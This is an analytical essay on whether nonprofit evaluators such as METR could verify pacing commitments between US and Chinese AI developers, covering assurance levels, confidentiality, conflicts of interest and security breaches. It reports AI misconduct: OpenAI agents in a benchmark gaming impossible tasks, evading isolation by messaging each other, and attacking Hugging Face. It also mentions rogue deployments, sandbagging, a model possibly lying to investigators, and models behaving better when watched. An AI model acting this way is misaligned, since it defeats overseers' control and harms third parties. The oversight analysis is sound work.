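# Nonprofit AI evaluators as attestors between US and Chinese developers

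## What an attestor would have to do, and who the nonprofit evaluators are

An attestor is a body that examines a company and tells others whether it kept a stated commitment, without disclosing the confidential evidence. Its statement, called an attestation, covers one named commitment over one named period. Financial auditors do something similar when they sign a company's accounts for investors who never see the ledgers. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. If an American and a Chinese developer each promised to hold back in some way, each would want proof that the other had done so, but neither would want to let the other inspect it.

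A small nonprofit that already examines developers from outside could act as an attestor. METR, which evaluates frontier models, is the obvious example. It is one of many third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices. Their current work is quite different from attesting about a developer to its rival in another country.

### The slowdown calls, the talks and the accord

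The question became a practical one in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on frontier companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading US developer, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. The plan has three steps. First, companies give embedded third-party evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and on limits to the pace. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Amodei sees the first step as the one that makes any promise about pace checkable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for anyone else.

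Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race when it made the proposal. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for tools to pace automated AI development. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) welcome such tools but warn that the science of verification is young and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible. They also report that China's foreign ministry called the proposal fearmongering. Singer attributes this response more to geopolitics than to fixed conviction, and thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

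Meanwhile, the two governments held consultations in September that covered AI and trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, and that the channel would let them warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later,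 EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added little that affects companies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the summit that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI. In EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposes global rules while Xi asks for coordination on safety. The agreement claimed in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) has only that minor outlet as its source and is hard to reconcile with Trump's stance. So the talks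 have produced a warning line, a plan to swap testing methods and a principle about military decisions. The warning line works only if the side that has an accident tells the other, and none of the three measures puts an inspector inside a company.

Outside checking is closer to happening within the United States. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no legal duty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

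*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire its external auditor, form the internal team and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. They report their findings to the company's own board, so the accord will create work for examiners but won't require anyone to share the findings with competitors, including Chinese ones.

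### One promise between two developers

In a hypothetical agreement, developer A in the United States and developer B in China each promise the other that from January to March they will not use any model above a set capability level inside the company unless three safeguards are running: a full log of the model's actions, a barrier between the model and the open internet, and human sign-off before the model starts a training run. In this example, the level is the ability to do a week of an AI researcher's work unaided.

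Internal use is hard for an attestor to check, and it is a realistic concern given Amodei's worry about AI that builds AI. Outsiders can test a product once it is on sale, and they can test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, without asking permission. But B could use a model in its own research for months without releasing it. A might notice that B was progressing faster, but there could be several innocent explanations for that.

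Mutual restraint suits A better than a mutual race, but the worst outcome for A is to hold back alone. B is in the same spot. B's assurance that all is well costs B nothing, and B would give it whether or not it were true. A's own engineers could settle the matter with a visit, except that they would leave knowing how B trains its models. (Leicht and Singer mention government agencies and mutual investigation by companies as other ways to check on pacing. Across the Pacific the trouble is plain enough: A will not trust B's government, and B will not admit A's.)

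So somebody else has to look. At each company that somebody would need to see:

- a complete inventory of models, including unreleased ones and intermediate versions, with records of computing use that would expose a training run missing from the list;
- each model's capability, from the attestor's own tests as well as the company's, with the safety filters off and with a check for sandbagging (a model doing worse on a test than it can);
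- which models the staff and automated agents actually use, and evidence that these are the ones the attestor tested;
- the safeguards at work: the logs, the network settings, the sign-off records, and any exceptions that managers granted;
- the people involved, in interviews, plus some protected way for an employee to report a model that is not on the list.

Most of these items follow the kinds of evidence that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes for audits of frontier companies. Nearly all of this evidence is non-public, consisting of unreleased models, internal records and staff testimony that only the developer can supply.

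The attestor may tell A only whether B kept the commitment from January to March, or that the evidence was inconclusive. It can add how thorough the examination was and whether B refused any request, since an attestor that hides refusals is worse than none. The attestor keeps confidential all test scores, model names and sizes, training methods, quantities of computing power and the names of staff who talked, as well as any weaknesses in the safeguards, which could be useful to thieves as well as competitors.

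B can keep the promise either by having no model above the level or by running such a model under the safeguards. The attestation has to read the same in both cases. If the attestor wrote that B's safeguards were in working order, A would learn that B had crossed the level, which could be B's most valuable secret. A would also learn from a finding of breach that B has such a model and is running it without the safeguards, and B would have to accept that exposure when it signed. B would also have to give up any silent exit, meaning a developer's right to leave an evaluation without the public learning that it took part. If B could withdraw quietly, A could infer nothing from later silence.

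### Testing, reviewing and attesting

The example contains three separate jobs, which discussions of AI oversight often run together.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether B's newest model can do a week of research unaided. It doesn't measure B's conduct, and B could be keeping its word even if the model scores far above the level.

A compliance review examines whether a developer did what it committed to do, in this case whether the log ran, the barrier held and the managers signed. It requires some capability testing, because the safeguards are due only above the level, but it consists mostly of checking records and conducting interviews. A compliance review can end with a report to B's own board, as it would under the accord.

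Attestation begins when the examiner tells A what it found. A is a competitor of the examined developer, cannot check the findings itself, and has reasons to distrust the examiner.

Evaluators in 2026 do the testing and, increasingly, the reviewing. Amodei's embedded evaluators would verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, which is compliance review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which is close to what A would like to know about B. But METR was reporting to the public on a state of affairs, and no rival was using the result to decide whether to keep its own promise.

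### Six requirements

The attestor needs *technical competence* to recognize when a model does badly on a test for reasons other than lack of ability. It also needs *access to non-public information*, because almost everything on the list above is held inside the company.

Both companies must trust the attestor to keep their information secret, because it would hold confidential records from A and B in the same quarter. Brundage and colleagues note that sharing an auditor can raise fears of information leaking from one company to another. They suggest borrowing practices from company mergers, such as clean rooms (isolated environments for examining sensitive material), and splitting an audit so that different auditors see different parts of the operation. Redaction, the removal of confidential material from a report before publication, also helps, but A cannot check anything that B removes.

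Existing practice has the most to offer on *independence*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists it with expertise among the things evaluators need, and rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues add cooling-off periods for people who move between auditor and developer, and want no auditor to depend heavily on one client. Other professions have set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues admit that frontier auditors may not be able to stay under it, because there are so few frontier companies to work for. For A and B, the attestor must also not answer to either government.

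An auditor working under the accord needs those four things, and one working between A and B needs two more. One is permission to work in both countries. Export controls, for instance, may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information, even if the developer wants to show it to them. A possible workaround is to pair evaluators, one in each country, that follow a shared protocol and check each other's results.

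The other is *credibility with the party that receives the attestation*. A cannot inspect the evidence, so the statement's value to A depends on how much A trusts the attestor. The same is true for B when the attestor reports on A. A body that American investors trust completely may have no credibility in Beijing. Secrecy makes this harder, because the less the attestor may show, the more the recipient has to rely on its reputation.

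### How deep the examination has to go

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in the length of the audit, the access auditors get and, most importantly, whether the auditors could catch a company trying to deceive them. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can examine the model's internals. Grey-box access falls between the two.

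| Level | Length | What auditors see | What can still escape them | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system; a little internal information | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000; achievable now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs; "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
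| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; detailed accounting of computing use; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several independent teams | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

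The paper describes its cost estimates as loose guesses, and its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment began soon after publication.

At AAL-1 the attestor could test the model that B hands over and read what B chooses to show. At AAL-2 it could repeat some of B's own tests, confirm that the model it tested is the one in use, and go through the sign-off records. Either level would expose carelessness, but not the breach that A fears, in which a company keeps an undeclared model on a separate cluster.

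Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be A's initial estimate of the probability that B is keeping the promise, and *d* the probability that the attestor would catch a deliberate breach. If the attestor never accuses a company that kept its word, then after a clean attestation A's estimate should be

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose A starts at 0.7. An attestor that would catch one deliberate breach in five moves A to about 0.74, which is hardly worth the disruption. One that would catch nine in ten moves A to 0.96. These figures are only illustrative. The attestor's credibility matters because *d* is the chance of catching a breach as A judges it. Even if the examination is superb, *d* is low when A thinks B has fooled or bribed the attestor.

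AAL-3 comes close to what the example needs. A sample conclusion at that level is that computing records confirm no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold, which A would welcome. But Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party, one who expects the company to exploit any opening, would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, and A is such a party. They say AAL-4 may ultimately be necessary to verify US-China cooperation on safety standards, and that seems right for the promise between A and B.

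Nobody could carry out an AAL-4 audit when the paper was written. It would involve unannounced inspections, destructive testing of hardware samples, bounties for whistleblowers, and several teams with no shared dependencies. According to the paper, it would probably also need governments for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. A small nonprofit could lead such an effort or do part of it, but could not do all of it.

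A and B could instead narrow the promise to "We run the safeguards on every model on this list." The attestor would not have to search for hidden models, and AAL-2 might be enough to confirm the promise, but A would get much less from it.

### The evaluators

That scale's nearly fifty authors include people from several organizations that might do this work: five from AVERI, three from METR and two from Apollo Research. Their authorship did not commit their employers to the conclusions. It is normal in a young profession for prospective auditors to help define the audit, but a Chinese developer could reasonably take this into account.

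METR, which Anthropic describes as a nonprofit, has the most relevant record. In October 2026, after a year in which METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR also investigated the incident with OpenAI's agents that alarmed Amodei. METR's access agreement (the contract that sets what an evaluator may see, for how long, and what it may publish) for the October assessment let Anthropic redact non-public information and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so. In November, Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into legislation (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

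The others are more specialised. SecureBio, which works on biological risk, also evaluates for Anthropic. AVERI, where Miles Brundage works, concentrates on how to audit frontier companies. Epoch AI is a research group that measures what models can do, so its work is closer to capability evaluation than to compliance review. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, a skill the sandbagging check at A and B would use. Anthropic has also taken on a for-profit evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

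METR is clearly a nonprofit, but reputation isn't enough to establish the legal form of the other evaluators, especially Apollo Research, without checking their current registration. Brundage and colleagues want both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, and an evaluator that finds paying clients has a reason to change its legal form. That form would matter to A and B, because an attestor with shareholders has an interest in keeping both of them as customers.

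## The case for using nonprofit evaluators

Anthropic says it gives outside evaluators access because it cannot publish all the evidence about its safety work. METR argues that the world needs ways to verify what developers are doing to reduce risk, and that this requires independent institutions able to analyse the evidence. A US developer and a Chinese developer would still have to agree on an evaluator.

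### The argument by elimination

One argument for using nonprofit evaluators is that the other candidates have conflicts of interest. A rival developer gains from whatever it learns during an inspection. A government agency serves its state. A commercial auditor wants the next contract, so it has a reason to go easy on the developer that hires it. A nonprofit that sells nothing to developers has none of these interests. It can report unwelcome findings without losing business, and it has no use for any training method it sees.

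Ruling out the rival as an inspector is sound, but a nonprofit will usually look less hard and know less. A's engineers would be the most motivated inspectors B could get, and they know where a developer would hide a training run. A could partly make up for this by writing questions and tests for the attestor to run at B, provided that B could strike out any meant to extract secrets.

The argument by elimination rules out American and Chinese government agencies, but it doesn't address agencies of third countries or international bodies. Governments also have legal powers and secure buildings that no nonprofit has. Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's employees. Bank supervisors work for a regulator, so the precedent supports using a government agency, which the argument rules out. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*,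 criticizes the comparison on this ground, since Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

Taking fees from the companies they audit is a real problem for commercial auditors, but a firm with hundreds of clients can survive losing one. A specialist evaluator has few frontier developers to work with, so losing one would do it more harm, whether or not it charges them.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that a nonprofit has no interests of its own. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. They say these concerns affected their judgment calls during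 drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Still, its need for future invitations puts an evaluator in much the same position as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

Critics also see an ideological interest. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has put much of its effort into AI risk. METR says that humanity could lose control of AI systems. An attestor that wants developers to slow down could be biased toward finding a breach, or it might overlook a small one to keep the agreement alive.

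The formula in the previous section left out false accusations. Let *f* be the probability that the attestor accuses a developer that kept its word. As before, *p* is A's initial estimate that B is keeping the promise and *d* is the chance of catching a deliberate breach. After an accusation, the probability that B is innocent is

$$\frac{pf}{pf + (1-p)d}$$

With *p* at 0.7, *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, about 21% of accusations would be wrong, and each wrong accusation could end the agreement. With *f* at 0.02, about 5% would be wrong. So A and B would both want an attestor that is slow to accuse, even though each also wants one that is hard to fool.

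A nonprofit therefore has interests, but they don't obviously favour either side. If METR wanted continued access to both A and B, it would have a reason to be lenient with both and no reason to pass B's secrets to A. This is a weaker case than the original argument makes, but the nonprofit still has an advantage over a rival or a rival's government.

### What METR has done since 2023

METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its posts, shows how its work has moved from testing models toward examining companies. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center that informally tested unreleased models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.

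| Period | What METR did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Informal tests before release; promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which a developer ties its safeguards to what its models can do; became a separate nonprofit in December |
| 2024 | Commented on draft US government guidance and on a proposed reporting rule; recruited for a project to test models' ability to do AI research |
| 2025 | Recommended changes to OpenAI's risk experiments on gpt-oss, an open-weight model; reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk |
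| January–June 2026 | Reviewed two Anthropic risk assessments; spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring; assessed risks at four companies together; tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release |
| July–November 2026 | Investigated the Hugging Face incident; tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release; attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks with Redwood Research, another AI safety group; placed a team inside Anthropic; reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report |

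In January 2025 METR argued that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them at release is an inadequate way to manage risk. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess whole companies periodically instead of single models. Company-wide assessments are closer to what A needs, because B's promise covers everything B runs between January and March.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first of these assessments, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR studied each company's most capable internal models, along with non-public information such as how the company used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could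 not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Four fierce competitors let one small organization hold confidential material from all of them at once, which is a useful precedent for A and B.

METR has also publicly disagreed with developers that give it access. Anthropic showed it the unredacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it doubted that Anthropic's tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have behaved better when it recognised that it was being tested. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. When Anthropic revised the report, METR published reviews of both versions and directed readers to its review of the original.

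METR's confidence came partly from weeks of public use of Opus 4.6 without a major incident. An attestor would not have this evidence for a model that B kept in-house.

The depth of access is respectable. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each place where a conclusion rested on non-public evidence. But answers to questions are reliable only if the person answering is honest. METR conceded after the 2025 pilot that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods would not withstand a developer that set out to game the review, which means a low *d* in the formula.

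METR used to deny that it oversaw anyone, and its staff said they had written one post specifically to dispel the belief that METR had official oversight relationships with all the labs and would speak up if something were seriously wrong. They did not want to make the companies seem safe when nobody had checked. They also thought that the labs' reluctance to give access was a bigger obstacle than METR's own limited capacity.

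That reluctance has eased, at least at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace there. Amodei's proposed role for embedded evaluators now includes verifying commitments. METR still cannot insist on staying, so the earlier denial remains partly true.

### The Hugging Face investigation

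METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is the best available evidence of how a nonprofit performs when something has gone wrong. In July, OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, mostly hoping to learn how the automated scorer worked.

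OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still running. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was contracting with METR. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed in a post the day before, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators charged no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

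The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. They returned because they could show that their evidence was incomplete. OpenAI had first given them about 80 transcripts of agents at work, then about 200 more. They also had a copy of the message board, so they could check one record against the other. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found 15 about the attack and could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

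OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple keyword search. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them, and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

An attestor could check B's list of models against B's computing records in the same way. The method depends on a second record that the company hasn't tailored to match the first. At OpenAI, it also depended on the company responding to bad news by handing over more data.

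OpenAI controlled the scope. It chose the dates covered, which excluded a later period in which agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind most of the attack or fetch data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response, which a compliance review would have to examine first.

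There was an odder limitation too. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents built from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were instances of that same model. The investigators found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. At B, an attestor would have to choose between analysing the records with B's own model, which A would distrust, and bringing in an American one, which B would presumably refuse. (An open-weight model on isolated machines might satisfy both, if it were good enough.)

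The investigators published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's post-mortem. OpenAI had reviewed the drafts and removed some material, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the investigators' assessment informed the company's analysis. The public got a detailed account of what the agents did and why, and OpenAI had no veto over the conclusions. That is a good result for six days of work on questions that the company was willing to have answered.

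### How METR protects secrets

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", and labels documents and chat channels accordingly. The strictest rules cover unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation may know what the model can do, when the evaluation takes place and which developer supplied it. Nobody else at METR can see the model's outputs. The researchers refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows the company's name.

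The policy covers accidental disclosure in detail. METR warns staff about meeting titles on the screens outside conference rooms and about betting on prediction markets where they have inside knowledge. It also warns them not to confirm that it lacks access to a particular model, since a few such denials would identify the model it does have. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

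Some of this would be useless between A and B. Both would know which company the attestor was examining, so a codename would hide nothing. The rules on who may see what would matter much more, and so would the technical security behind them. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means that an outside auditor has examined the design of its security controls at a single date. (The Type II version tests whether such controls actually worked over a period of months.)

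The obvious objection to using nonprofit evaluators is that somebody will break into their systems. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents from that spring. The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material ran AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in AI-written code switched off the server's login, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for its API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models, and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

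The stolen key worked only for public models. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations produce heavy use and strange errors all the time, and partly because free credits came with no spending limit.

In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was meant to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included data from a sensitive category, which covers outputs from private models and reasoning that developers normally hide. An independent security researcher found and reported the exposure, and METR paid a bounty. The attackers had touched the same entry point in passing.

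METR says that, as far as it knows, nobody took sensitive data in either incident. It reports no exposure of its most sensitive category of data, which B would care about most and which includes model designs, training processes and release dates. Calif, a security consultancy, checked METR's findings on the March theft and made its own assessment. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added spending alerts.

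METR deserves credit for disclosing more detail than most companies would. The May incident is the more worrying one for B, even though nobody stole anything, because METR's barriers depend on staff categorizing data correctly, and in this case they hadn't. The attackers in both incidents also appear to have been ordinary thieves. An organization that held the training secrets of a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one would attract intelligence services, and METR's disclosures don't show how it would fare against them.

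### Only American developers so far

METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners in its pilot risk assessments. All are American except London-based DeepMind, which is American-owned. METR has also tested Chinese open-weight models, which did not require such a partnership.

All five companies also chose to take part, so METR's record covers only developers that saw some advantage in being examined. If METR gave one company's secrets to another, it would lose access to all of them, and the injured company could sue it in an American court. Those pressures may explain METR's discretion as well as its internal rules do. A Chinese developer would have less leverage over METR, because it has never given METR anything it could withdraw, and it would be less comfortable suing in an American court.

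METR's audience has been similarly one-sided. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president told a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" that policymakers need reliable facts about how AI systems have behaved. The senators could use those facts without asking whose side METR was on, but B would have to ask that before relying on anything METR told it about A.

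## The case that evaluators with Western staff and offices cannot be neutral

The case against Western evaluators is that neutrality depends on what the parties believe. An evaluator could examine a US and a Chinese developer by the same standard, report honestly on both, and still fail. If the Chinese developer thinks the evaluator is on the US developer's side, it will keep the evaluator out or ignore its reports. FIFA similarly does not give a World Cup match to a referee from either competing country, however fair that referee may be.

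METR applies a version of this test to itself. Its conflict-of-interest policy, which Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, tells staff to write down every potential conflict, imagine publishing the list, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. An agreement between a US developer and a Chinese one would have to satisfy a reasonable outsider in each country, including one in China who has read for years about American sanctions on Chinese companies.

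Distrust of this kind makes the bargain unequal. Suppose METR examines both companies, with *p* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.9 as before, so that a clean attestation about B raises A's estimate to 0.96. B gets an equally clean attestation about A, but suspects that METR might cover for an American company. If *q* is the probability that B gives to a cover-up, B's estimate becomes

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d(1-q))}$$

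With *q* at one half, that is 0.81. B has opened its records as widely as A did and got much less reassurance for it. (If METR accused A of a breach, B would find that very convincing, precisely because METR comes from A's side. But an agreement that works produces mostly clean attestations.)

### How the evaluators look from Beijing

A Chinese official making this case might start with where the evaluators are based. METR is in Berkeley, California, and has worked out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. SecureBio is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Apollo Research started in London.

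Critics would next point to METR's ties to governments. METR belongs to the AI Safety Institute Consortium of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It also has a small paid contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute is both a partner and a donor, while METR lists no Chinese partner.

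METR's tie to NIST is the most awkward because METR would approach B as a member of a consortium run by an agency that Congress funds to evaluate Chinese models like B's. Leaders of the House China committee asked NIST's AI Safety Institute to benchmark Chinese models against American ones and to help companies stop Chinese theft of AI technology, according to the Lokmat Times. For the 2026 financial year, lawmakers gave NIST $10 million to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's frontier models and to estimate how far they trail American ones, as The Star reported in *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026).

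The link is weaker than it sounds, because the consortium started with more than 200 members, including many companies and universities, and belonging to it doesn't mean that METR helps test Chinese models for the government. But B's lawyers wouldn't need proof that it does to advise against taking the risk.

Some Chinese readers already see American evaluations as a way to suppress China. In a recent report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated the report and warned in an introduction, carried in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), that talk of "security threats" serves to lobby the American state into suppressing China. The journal was criticizing one hawkish think tank, and its view isn't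 an official position on METR. But METR has also tested Chinese open-weight models, and anyone who shares the journal's view has little reason to see those tests as neutral.

An evaluator could deal with part of this problem through hiring. If the team at B's site included Chinese citizens and people from countries such as Singapore and Brazil, it could read the logs and interview staff in Chinese, and no single government could easily pressure all its members. This would address the complaint that Westerners are judging a Chinese company, but the team would still work for an organization with Western offices that is subject to Western courts.

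It also creates a new difficulty, because a Chinese citizen who works in Berkeley needs an American visa. B may see the visa as a hold over that person, while American officials may worry that the same person will leak information to Beijing. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) mentions background and reference checks on new staff. A check thorough enough to satisfy one government might make the inspector unacceptable to the other.

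### People who move between evaluators and developers

The people who test American models often know the people who build them, and some have done both jobs. For example, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 describe their careers in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak came to OpenAI from Anthropic and was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI, led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and then went back to OpenAI. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before joining OpenAI.

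People also move from developers to evaluators. Bak-Coleman points out that Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. An Anthropic employee left for METR in September 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face incident while at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's staff list. These individual cases don't establish a rate of movement, but METR has only about 35 employees, so a few moves make a difference.

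Some METR staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has disclosed. Gyges adds that METR thanked Holden Karnofsky in its early work, and that he now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from examining Anthropic if the accountants' rules applied to it. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. That would be cheap and would give B some information, though B might distrust an American accounting firm as well.

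These moves expose B to leaks as well as favouritism. An inspector who spends the spring inside B and joins OpenAI in the summer takes knowledge of B's training methods along, even without copying any files.

The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but the evaluators' own standard looks weak on this point. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AEF-1 employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who is examining a company he co-founded when his sister, who still works there, offers him a job at four times his salary.

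A and B would need inspectors to observe one waiting period before they start work, to reduce loyalty to a former employer, and another after they leave, to protect secrets. The field moves so fast that many of those secrets would be stale after a year. The second period is harder to enforce because California generally voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. An attestor could instead keep departing staff on paid leave. A and B could also promise not to hire them, but they would need legal advice first because American antitrust law forbids some no-hire agreements between competitors.

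A waiting period doesn't remove a conflict of interest that comes from a marriage, a friendship or a shared office. An inspector with one of these ties has to step aside, and an organization of 35 people quickly runs out of substitutes.

### The American objections

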